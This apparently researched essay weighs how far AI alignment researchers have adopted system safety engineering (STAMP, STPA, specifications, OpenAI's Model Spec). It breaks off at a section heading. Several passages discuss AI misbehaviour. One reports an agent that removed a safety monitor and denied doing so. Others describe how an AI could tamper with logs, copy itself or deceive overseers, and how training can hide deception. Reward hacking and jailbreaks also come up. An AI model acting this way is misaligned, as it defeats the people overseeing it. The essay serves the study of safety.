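# What AI Alignment Researchers Have Conceded to System Safety Critics

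## What did system safety critics ask of alignment research, and what would count as conceding it?

System safety is the engineering discipline that prevents accidents by controlling hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations. Its methods are common in aviation, defence and car-making. AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A group of safety engineers and allied scholars, the system safety critics, have long complained that alignment researchers use "safety" to mean the good behaviour of a model (the trained program that turns inputs into outputs), while safety engineers use it to mean the absence of accidents wherever people use the model. Since 2020 the critics have published a series of papers and essays setting out what they want changed.

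### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most of the critics' arguments go back to Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson, an engineer at MIT, begins by arguing that a system can be unsafe even if none of its parts fail. Her example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft unfolded its legs during its descent, and the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. Both the legs and the software met their requirements, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact.

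Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Neither property guarantees the other, and sometimes they conflict. Strengthening a tank makes it rupture less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure will be higher and the damage may be worse. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while poisoning the neighbourhood. Conversely, an operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable but may prevent an accident when the procedure is wrong.

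Safety engineers therefore call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and doesn't belong to any part alone. In a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it in the mall is far more dangerous. Software can likewise be safe in one system and dangerous in another. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was harmless in that rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

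Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control. It has three elements. Safety constraints limit what the system may do, for example by setting a maximum pressure in a reactor. Controllers enforce these constraints in a hierarchy that runs from valves and control programs through operators and managers up to regulators, with orders passing down and feedback passing up. Each controller acts on a process model, its representation of the thing it controls. When the model is wrong, the controller takes an action that fits the model but not the actual situation. In STAMP, a hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough.

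The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, involves all three elements. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes how operators restarted a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and gave off gas. An automatic device then closed the discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The vessel burst even though the protection devices had worked as designed.

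Leveson finds similar problems higher in the hierarchy. The operators had no training in start-ups and had written their own instructions for this one. Inspectors checked mainly that Shell had the right documents. Similar reactions had occurred at other Shell sites without causing an explosion, but the belief that the catalyst was inert persisted. Explaining the accident in hindsight is easier than predicting it would have been, but the analysis shows why better valves would not have helped much.

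### Why alignment researchers look at the model

Alignment researchers start from a different worry, that an AI model may pursue something other than what its developers had in mind. Developers don't write a modern model's rules by hand but train it, adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI developer Anthropic, and five colleagues, defined an accident as a case in which a system built for a designer's objective produced harmful and unexpected results. Under that definition, the objective and the training are the obvious places to look. Training is also a practical place to make repairs, because one model serves a vast number of uses and a repair made in training reaches all of them, while a safeguard in one application protects only that application. Researchers who expect models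 to outgrow their overseers add that a capable model with the wrong aims, unlike a faulty valve, might work to defeat the safeguards around it.

### The demands

Six texts carry most of the critics' case.

1. Study accidents that have happened, and the engineering practice behind them. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2020, took three problems from the 2016 agenda and set them beside real deployments. Alignment researchers had, for instance, worked on "safe interruptibility", the question of whether a human can stop a system in the middle of its task. The Tesla that hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016 was interruptible in that sense. Its driver had come to rely on the automation and did not interrupt it. Raji and Dobbe drew three requests from such cases: attend to mistakes in building and maintaining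 systems, check theoretical problem statements against real events, and count the effects on people other than the designer.

2. Look for hazards in the whole system, and give someone the job of controlling each one. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, restates seven lessons from Leveson's book for AI. Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, complains that AI safety work has concentrated on the objective function, the model and its data. A controller, he writes, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of it. His example of their absence is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The risk-scoring system worked from illegitimate inputs, with no model of what a false accusation would do to a family and no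 constraint against making one. Dobbe also asks for audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, and for a culture in which people can report trouble without fear of blame. He warns that none of this will carry over to AI easily.

3. Treat alignment as a statement of how a model should function, and do not count it as a safety measure. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, made this argument in 2023 in work on risk assessment and assurance. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, summarise it, alignment and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) refine the requirements for a model's behaviour. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements as well.

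4. Stop assuming that safety is a property of models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, trace several practices to that assumption: companies' spending on red teaming (paid attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release), the rush to repair brittle alignment techniques, calls to restrict openly available models, and the search for an amount of training computation above which the law should step in. A model that nobody can misuse, the two computer scientists argue, is as unlikely as a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

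5. Derive the requirements for a model from the setting in which people will use it. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The survey had concluded that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe replied that this was a finding about reliability. A face recognition system becomes more dangerous in malicious hands as it becomes more accurate, while aviation lives comfortably with wrong weather forecasts, because crews get updated measurements and train for surprises.

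6. Give safety work power over decisions. Kroll and colleagues go through Challenger, Chernobyl, the Boeing 737 MAX and other disasters, and most of the lessons they draw concern management: incentives, permanent rush, the suppression of bad news, the habit of blaming operators. They want people who raise dangers to have protected channels and a real capacity to affect decisions, records that let an investigator trace a design back to the choices behind it, and research into whether safety documents reduce risk at all. They ask what use a red team audit is if leadership ships the product after it fails.

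Some of these demands require much larger concessions than others. An alignment researcher can read accident reports or carry out a hazard analysis without giving anything up. Agreeing with Khlaaf is harder, because it means no longer calling much of the field's output "safety". Only the companies that employ researchers can grant power over a launch.

Involving outsiders, as the critics demand, takes time and patience. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people, including municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society groups, to map a tool that helps a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The maps then fed into a hazard analysis using STPA, the method built on STAMP. The participants identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed, such as a citizen's inability to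 contest a wrong decision. However, the tool applies written rules, and a general-purpose model with millions of users would be much harder to map.

Some of the critics' requests are about which risks to focus on rather than about engineering. Kroll and colleagues object to talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and think the concern with existential risk draws attention from harms already under way. Many alignment researchers took up the subject because of existential risk. They could accept everything Leveson says about accidents and still worry about that risk, because an STPA analysis begins when the people with a stake in a system name the losses they want to prevent, and those can include the loss of human control over an AI.

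### "Safe frontier model" as an oxymoron

Dobbe made the strongest demand in November 2023, weeks after governments and technology companies met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. In his AlgoSoc opinion piece, *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and wrote that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are unsafe by design.

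His reason is what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit what an engineer can build, but software has no such limit, so it grows until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Dobbe thinks large language models are the extreme case, and that the problem gets worse when other firms build products on a model they cannot inspect. He therefore expected little from licensing or certifying frontier models, which he thought would help companies keep their products secret.

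The slogan is hard to reconcile with the theory behind it. If safety belongs only to systems, then a model on its own can be neither safe nor unsafe, and Leveson's column lists the belief that software itself can be unsafe as a misconception. In Dobbe's own example, weather forecasts are an unreliable component in a safe system. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who wrote after attending a STAMP workshop at MIT (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), draws a far more relaxed conclusion from the same premise. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* imagines a system that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog". However clever the model inside may be, the system will not let it do anything else. This is true because the output is so narrow. A model that writes and runs its own code has no such limit unless an engineer builds one.

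Dobbe's 2025 version is easier to defend. Asked whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "in some ways, yes", and advises using a simpler model or no model for many safety-critical jobs. He reasons that a hazard analysis needs a stated use, which a product sold for every use lacks. A company whose business is frontier models could accept every other demand on the list and still have to refuse this one. The natural response is to divide safety measures between the model and its surroundings. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, places some measures in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment, and calls for judgement about which goes where. Whether that is enough depends on how much a developer can know about deployments it does not run.

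### Conceding and converging

A concession is a change of position in response to criticism. Alignment researchers can move toward system safety in several ways without making one.

One is independent discovery. Long before the critics wrote about language models, Google's engineers had developed Site Reliability Engineering, a discipline for keeping large internet services running, and had asked colleagues from safety-critical industries how they worked. Their handbook came out in 2016. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI researcher David Krueger said that AI safety is not a purely technical problem and that alignment does not solve it. His position resembles Dobbe's, but his reasons are economic: safety costs money, and because it is a common good, no company has enough reason to pay for it.

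A company may also adopt risk management because the law requires it, without being persuaded of its merits. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and Dobbe wrote his 2025 response partly to influence the code of practice that spells them out. Accidents can also lead companies to adopt safety practices without any argument, as in the aviation saying "checklists are written in blood", which Kroll and colleagues quote.

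The critics and the alignment researchers also overlap. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay against safety as a model property, also co-wrote the International AI Safety Report that Dobbe criticised a year later. Andrew Smart, the second author of *Unsafe at any AUC*, works at Google Research. On the alignment side, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) was written by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* comes from a full-time alignment researcher whose former colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. When people like these bring in an idea from engineering, they may simply be using what they already know.

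To count as conceding, a researcher or company should name the critics or their literature after the criticism appeared, and give up a position they held before. A resemblance between two documents shows at most that the two sides converged, which may protect people just as well but doesn't show that the critics persuaded anyone.

### Words, methods, decisions, outcomes

A borrowed idea can change what people say, how they work, what they decide, or the eventual outcome. Each change needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

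A text is enough to show a concession in vocabulary. The first International AI Safety Report made one without changing its underlying concept of safety. It correctly defined system safety as a matter of both engineering and management, and Dobbe credited it for that. But he also pointed out that the executive summary omitted the idea, and that the glossary still defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs.

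A team that changes its method produces work that outsiders can examine, such as a list of losses, a diagram of who controls what, and a record of hazards it did not know about when it started. Documents alone are weak evidence, because an organisation can produce them for show. Leveson cites the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Kandahar in 2006. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's assessors had set out to show that it was safe rather than look for what might make it unsafe. This is paper safety, in which documents confirm a decision already made.

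The harder test is whether an organisation postpones a launch, or withdraws or redesigns a product, because of what an analysis found. Organisations with respectable methods regularly fail this test. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company already had a way for managers to review how its test drivers behaved, but Raji and Dobbe report that managers rarely used it. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank then changed the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.

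Site Reliability Engineering uses an error budget, which sets in advance how much a service may fail before new features have to wait. Leadership can usually override the budget, but doing so is deliberately burdensome, and the engineers must write up what happened. Kroll and colleagues qualify the comparison, noting that the budget accepts some failure, which safety engineering tries to avoid, and that it works only because executives committed themselves beforehand.

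Nobody can directly count the accidents that a safety method prevents. An accident proves that a safeguard failed, but a year without one may be luck. The closest substitute is a blind trial, in which analysts apply a method to a system whose problems are known to someone else but not to them. Leveson describes one at a fertiliser plant. A qualified team had examined the design with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, and generated 436 actions, but missed a requirement to close a gas supply valve in certain conditions. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Researchers then gave the same early design information to an STPA team that knew nothing of the fire, and compared the two sets of results. Leveson invented STPA, so she is not a neutral source on its performance, and the trial covered only one plant. But the trial's design is sound, and it would suit an AI system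 whose developer has recorded its failures and kept them from the analysts.

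## What have alignment researchers granted in so many words, and what have they refused?

Alignment researchers who discuss system safety by name mostly accept its lessons about organisations and society, but are much less willing to apply it to the model itself. One of them, Rohin Shah, made this distinction in 2020, before most of the critics' papers appeared.

### Alignment as one constraint in a larger structure

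Shah read Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* because Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, recommended it. Shah enjoyed the book and summarised it in his weekly newsletter, including its claims that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety and that blame is the enemy of safety. But he warned readers that the book deals mainly with machinery and that they should not expect its conclusions to apply directly to AI.

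His reasons come from systems theory, which underlies STAMP. An analyst can understand some systems by studying each part separately and adding up the results. Others, such as a gas, have so many nearly random parts that statistics describes them well. Systems theory is for the cases in between, whose parts interact too much for separate study and are too organised for averages to mean much. Society is such a case, so Shah expected safety constraints and layers of controllers to help people think about AI's effects on it. One of his examples was the risk that AI produces dangerous technologies before anyone is ready for them. An analyst could sketch the controllers that ought to prevent this, and might arrive at a constraint on the AI, such as a duty to report important inventions to a committee. Shah thought that AI governance researchers were already doing this kind of work under other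 names.

He did not think the approach offered as much to technical work on alignment. Researchers in that field usually study "a fairly unitary system", such as a single neural network, and Shah saw no real hierarchy in it to analyse. He added that an image classifier does have levels, with edge detectors low down and dog-face detectors higher up. But nobody had a vocabulary for the levels inside an advanced AI, or a way to control the middle ones, so researchers could only adjust the incentives they gave the system or speculate about what was happening inside it.

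Shah then fit his own work into Leveson's scheme. He argued that whatever safety constraints society eventually settles on will be easier to enforce if engineers can already enforce the constraint that the AI tries to do what its operator wants. He left several other risks to governance, democracy and the police.

This makes alignment only one part of safety, which is close to what Khlaaf later argued. Shah granted it, however, without changing his research or withdrawing any earlier claim. A difficulty also remains, because in Leveson's framework a controller needs feedback, and an operator can see what an AI does but not what it is trying to do. Even perfect alignment would prevent only some accidents, since at Moerdijk an AI that did what its operators wanted would still have warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene.

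The word "unitary" is also less accurate than it used to be. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and points out that people use a product that also includes memory, monitoring and usage policy enforcement. "Safety is much more than model behavior," the company writes, a view Narayanan and Kapoor share.

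Some of Shah's readers rejected more of system safety than he did. One picked up Leveson's book after a course on machine-learning safety recommended it. This reader doubted that constraints could control an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do almost any intellectual work a person can), but thought the chapter on STPA might help with designing safety interlocks, and otherwise recommended the chapter on management and safety culture.

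### Achiam's demand for a specification

Achiam was much blunter than Shah. On Twitter in 2021 he counted himself among the people worried about existential risk, and called their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" one of the dumbest mistakes clever people had ever made. The following year he said they should "actually write a damn specification", however painful the work. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of application, what the AI should do and how much error was tolerable.

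Achiam spoke for few of his colleagues, as he acknowledged, and his tweets don't show what OpenAI thought. The company did put him in charge of a "mission alignment" team in 2024 to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. But it later moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

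A long specification is an odd thing to take from Leveson, who uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example of a system that was lost even though its software met its specification. The more useful part of Achiam's proposal is to write requirements "for various application areas". Unlike a single list of good behaviour for a general-purpose model, separate requirements for, say, a medical assistant and a coding tool would start from the setting in which people use the AI, as Dobbe asks.

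After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, a contributor to an online forum for alignment researchers argued that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating what people can safely use it for and showing that it meets a standard for that use. Engineers verify a product by comparing it with its requirements. They can rate a metal rod for a certain load over a certain range of temperatures, so that someone building a larger machine can decide whether the rod will do. The contributor said that language models have no such ratings, and that red teams look for failures they already know about, with no standard for deciding when a model has passed.

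Other researchers on the forum liked the intuition more than the conclusion. One objected that writing a standard for a rod doesn't change its strength, although putting an unrated rod in a car would be foolish. The author accepted that the point was really about how confidently people claim safety.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, another commenter said that only applications can be unsafe, but made an exception for "exotic concerns about inner-optimizers". These are trained models that have acquired aims of their own, and they are what many alignment researchers fear most, so the exception removes much of the concession. The same commenter thought that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4, had shown something real about the model, namely that it was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways in any system that was not already dangerous without it. Such a finding would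 impress nobody in another industry; a carmaker, for example, would not be praised for proving that its entertainment system never takes over the steering and drives the car off a cliff.

### Byrnes accepts the engineering and rejects the specification

The fullest reply to Achiam came in February 2026 from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had spent about five years as a physicist at an engineering firm. He worked on early designs there, while colleagues built the equipment that had to work. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* begins with what he saw them do:

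- They knew exactly what a device was supposed to do in every situation they cared about.
- They knew the conditions it would meet, including heat, vibration and people trying to interfere with it.
- They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. The predictions allowed for broken parts, which is why such devices usually need redundancy, safety margins and regular inspections.
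- They compared the predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. A good test produced a mass of measurements and not only a pass, because a mismatch could expose something nobody had considered.
- They did not count on the device until it had gone through realistic full-scale tests and the measurements again matched.
- They assembled it with meticulous record-keeping, checking the code against the specification and the specification against what users needed.
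- They cared about getting it right when nobody was watching, and their organisation analysed faults and near misses.

Byrnes then asks how anyone could do this for an AI that makes a fortune the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running a company. His colleagues' sensors had to report a quantity at fixed intervals, within set limits for noise and drift. Nobody could have written a comparable specification for Bezos in 1994, when Amazon's cloud computing business was not yet even an idea. An AI in his position would work on tasks that people cannot now imagine. It would judge its success by an intuition formed over years of local experience, and it would make too many decisions too quickly for people to check. It would be valuable because its owners could not have told it what to do. Byrnes therefore thinks Achiam's hundreds of pages would be useless, and that the existential-risk researchers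 who have started writing specifications since 2022 are wasting their time.

However, he still thinks alignment researchers need engineering practices. His colleagues tested their instrument for the Parker Solar Probe against heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. He argues that the same would be true of AGIs that had the opportunity to take power permanently. In his view, engineers developed the practices on his list because nothing else gets a new system to work the first time in an unfamiliar place. He calls them the "bare minimum" because the task is hopeless without them and still very difficult with them. He guesses that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how to write or test one.

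The two halves together imply that nobody is ready to build such an AI, which is why Byrnes redirects Achiam's complaint. He says that existing AI companies, and probably future ones, lack the ability, culture and time for this kind of engineering, and mostly lack the desire. If ignoring such engineering is a grave mistake, then in his view OpenAI and its competitors are making it. Byrnes offers little support for this beyond a reference to a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, but the system safety critics say much the same about management.

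### Forbidding outcomes instead of describing behaviour

Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey either the letter or the spirit of a list of prohibitions. He argues that an AI that obeys only the letter will find loopholes, however long the list is, and that the list could have a single item, "Don't do bad things", if the AI obeyed its spirit. He had anticipated the reply that engineers need only specify what the AI must not do. One commenter remarked that the law already contains a long list of such things.

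A commenter who knew STAMP offered a different version, in which engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid and then the system states in which outside events could cause them. If lightning would destroy a device, the design has to prevent the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm, but nobody needs to describe everything else the device may do.

Byrnes's point about loopholes does not fully answer this, because it concerns rules that the AI interprets. In STAMP, something other than the AI can enforce a constraint. Another commenter suggested a switch, isolated from all networks, that cuts the power to a data centre. It is simple enough to engineer to a high standard, and it has no wording for the AI to exploit. The commenter thought the switch would be worth having even if nobody knew beforehand when to use it. But by Leveson's account, a controller also needs feedback and an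 accurate process model. Operators who believe the AI is behaving well will not use the switch.

One researcher from the alignment side has accepted nearly all of Leveson's framework but still thinks that AI strains it. This researcher modelled the loss of control over AI for the UK government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, using one of Leveson's generic control diagrams as a starting point for some of the work. In a 2026 essay, the researcher calls safety a property of systems, denies that disasters ever have a single root cause, and treats loss of control as a process that unfolds through many failures rather than one decisive moment. The essay's diagram places research teams and monitoring above the AI agent, company leadership above those, and courts, regulators and the public at the top. Shah could not find this hierarchy because he was looking inside the network.

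The strain arises because an AI agent can act on any of the levels above it. It might tamper with the logs that its developer relies on, copy itself to computers that nobody monitors, or deceive the staff who oversee it. The catalyst at Moerdijk could do none of these things. Under the STAMP reply, engineers no longer need a complete description of what an AI should do, but they would still have to show that their controls hold against something that may be working to defeat them, under conditions they cannot fully reproduce in a test.

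### The dry indoor track

Byrnes's case centres on distribution shift, the difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. It came up when a commenter proposed starting with narrow tasks, such as getting a language model to succeed at certain kinds of hacks 99.99% of the time in a single run. The commenter said vehicle engineering is worth doing even though it does not solve every problem that cars cause for society.

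Byrnes compared this to a plan for engineering vehicles that stay on a dry, warm, indoor track and never exceed 10 kilometres an hour. Even a single car engineered that way would fail at speed in cold rain, so his complaint is not about the complexity of traffic. He distinguishes reliability, by which he means doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, which means continuing to work when the situation changes. He is willing to believe that language models can reach 99.99% reliability. On robustness, he notes that despite years of work, nobody has yet built a model that users cannot jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions.

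Another commenter was willing to restrict AI to narrow tasks. An AI that only produces mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, or that only writes software inside a sealed environment, could speed up research with little other effect on the world. High-reliability engineering would then focus on keeping the system contained. This resembles Dobbe's advice to use a simpler model wherever one will do. Byrnes has no technical objection to narrow systems, but he expects companies to build broader ones anyway, because an AI that could found and run businesses by itself would be worth so much money. The remaining dispute is about what people will choose to build, which neither Leveson's methods nor Byrnes's list can settle.

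Byrnes is less convincing on gradual progress. If AI improves in small steps, developers might learn from the mistakes of each model before they build the next. He replies that someone who fears a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by first testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths. This analogy holds only if the danger can't be detected below some threshold, but some misbehaviour does appear in weaker models, and developers can study it. Byrnes's real reason for pessimism is that a world with millions of fast, cooperating AIs, all still learning, would be too different from any test environment for those lessons to carry over, which is plausible, though the analogy doesn't prove it.

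Another commenter, with a background in highly reliable computer networks, argued that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, the problem becomes the familiar engineering one of building a reliable system out of unreliable parts. The commenter acknowledged that somebody would still have to monitor the AIs that monitor the others. Engineers know how to build such systems when the parts fail independently, but copies of one model share their training and are likely to share its flaws. They are therefore exposed to common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Shah's 2020 summary had already reported Leveson's warning about assuming independence.

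A third engineer, from large cloud services, said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, the sacrifices needed for each further step far outweigh the improvement. The team has to spend more money, give up features and make changes more slowly. The engineer expected companies that made these sacrifices to lose to those that did not, which supports Byrnes's verdict on the industry without assuming that anyone has bad character.

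### OpenAI's rulebook after October 2026

One commenter explained that the argument may seem strange to people inside AI companies because much of their safety work on products like ChatGPT consists of writing an enormous specification. It covers everything from bioweapons to medical advice to whether the model is conscious, and it grows as models become more capable. In 2022, Achiam complained that almost nobody in alignment wanted to write such a document. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. In November 2026, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues observed in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world had begun to publish them.

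OpenAI defended the practice in March 2026. It argued that a model cannot work out from intelligence alone which trade-offs people want between competing values, and that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the public would have nothing specific to dispute. It added that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently. The company conceded that some rules had only compensated for weak models. For example, it once told models to show their work before answering problems that require calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. It also did not expect rules to ever capture everything that matters.

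OpenAI changed its emphasis seven months later. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models must use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style.

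This seems to support Byrnes only partly, because OpenAI mainly cut guidance on style. After more than two years of writing down how a general-purpose model should behave, the company now relied more on the model's judgment, and a document organised by values is closer to his idea of specifying a disposition. But it kept the ranking of whose instructions prevail, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it expanded its guidance on the side effects of a model's actions.

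In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the Model Spec and found them alike in philosophy and in practice. He still classes the document as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character. He lists new rules that require the model not to delegate forbidden acts, to support human attempts to correct it or shut it down, and to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. Some passages about disposition became shorter. OpenAI had counted "love humanity" and "be curious" as style, which annoyed Mowshowitz. The company also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can, though this may change little in practice.

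The revision somewhat supports Byrnes on whether anyone can write out in advance what a general AI should do, but it does not help him against written prohibitions, which OpenAI has kept. Achiam has got the pages he asked for, but not the engineering content. The Spec describes a model rather than its applications, and it does not state how much error each application can tolerate. The nearest equivalent is a set of tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) released in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the document. To turn those compliance scores into tolerances, someone would have to decide which score is too low for each use.

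Byrnes's deeper objection was that nobody can yet show that a model will obey either a rule or a value, and the revision does not address it. OpenAI says that its models do not fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had disclosed only a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

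When OpenAI explained in March why it writes the Model Spec, it compared the document to a constitution and case law and did not mention safety engineering, so it would be a stretch to call the Spec a concession to the critics.

### Engineers who share the worry

The ExxonMobil veteran whose review MIRI published in December 2025 accepts the standards of industrial risk management and draws a harsher conclusion from them than the critics do. In a well-run refinery, managers routinely accept at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA tolerates a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. The reviewer uses 5 to 10% as the risk of human extinction from AI, which was the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts.

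The reviewer admits that the comparison is rough, since it sets the total risk from a whole field beside the annual risk of individual projects and leaves out AI's benefits, but the gap is still enormous. Byrnes uses the Manhattan Project's fear of igniting the atmosphere as an analogy. The physicist Arthur Compton faced that fear and resolved to leave if the probability exceeded 3 in a million, and the physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate it. AI developers have no theory that would allow such a calculation, and the reviewer knows of no major developer that has published an estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions.

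The review also draws a distinction between evident and hidden failures that applies directly to alignment work. Operators notice evident failures during normal operation, but not hidden ones, such as a flat spare tire. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by giving it an opportunity to do so. If they then train the model to pass that test, they may teach it to conceal deception, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. A safety engineer would recognise this problem, which arises from looking for safety inside the model.

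The reviewer says, however, that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people, though the reviewer still uses its concepts as aids to intuition. The reviewer recommends not building such an AI until humanity knows how to do so safely, on the principle that mature industries do not start operations whose safety they cannot assure. MIRI published the piece in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The piece also takes its methods from reliability engineering and probabilistic risk assessment, which Leveson criticises, so it is better evidence of respect for engineers in general than of a turn to system safety.

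In 2026 a practising systems safety engineer who also campaigns on existential risk reported knowing of no meaningful use of the discipline in AI safety. The engineer had designed safety cases and attended police-led investigations of failure sites. Whenever the engineer talked with certain AI organisations, people there seriously doubted that systems safety methods applied and preferred computer science techniques. The engineer thinks many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, or deny that AI poses a risk at all, and that alignment researchers who rightly reject the idea that old methods transfer unchanged sometimes dismiss the whole discipline.

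This engineer agrees with Byrnes about specifications. After years of writing requirements for autonomous machines, the engineer's team had learned to assume that a system would interpret every instruction in the most inconvenient way possible, and that "just write better rules" is not a serious answer, because no one can list everything that might happen. Safe operation depends instead on restricting where the machine works, layering the controls, having outsiders challenge the design and stating assumptions about failure openly. Byrnes gives little attention to restricting where an AI works, because he expects the market to reject it.

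The report of scepticism is one engineer's account of conversations with unnamed organisations. It still counts against the convenient explanation that the two fields are distant because safety engineers dismiss existential risk and so get a cool reception. This engineer takes the risk as seriously as any alignment researcher, and met the same doubts about the methods.

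## Have research agendas moved from the model to the setting in which it is used?

A research agenda is a published list of problems that its authors want other people to work on. Agendas influence a field more than individual researchers' remarks do, because students choose projects from them and funders use them to decide what to fund. Between 2016 and 2026, the main agendas in AI safety added many problems beyond the model itself. Most of these concern either society as a whole or the developer's own computers, and far fewer concern the hospitals, offices and public agencies where models are used.

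### The cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should not throw away things that belong to somebody, but nobody has time to check every item.
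- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot takes habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its problems by where the design process goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, may know the right one but lack the resources to evaluate it often, or may train the system on too little data or on bad data. All of these errors occur while the model is being made. The scheme does not cover errors by the organization that uses the system, such as a manager buying the wrong robot or staff no longer monitoring it.

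Distributional shift resembles Leveson's example of the gun in the desert and the mall, since the same robot is harmless in one building and dangerous in another. But Amodei and colleagues proposed changing the robot, so that it would detect unfamiliar surroundings and then act cautiously or ask a person. A safety engineer would also want to know who moved the robot to the new building and whether anyone had to approve the move.

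The 2016 agenda praised engineers who work on the safety of physical systems for their formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) of the collision avoidance system for American aircraft. It added that these engineers had not focused much on modern machine learning, where such proofs are often impossible. It treated them mainly as a source of proofs and said little about what they know of organisations.

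### From "external" to "systemic" safety

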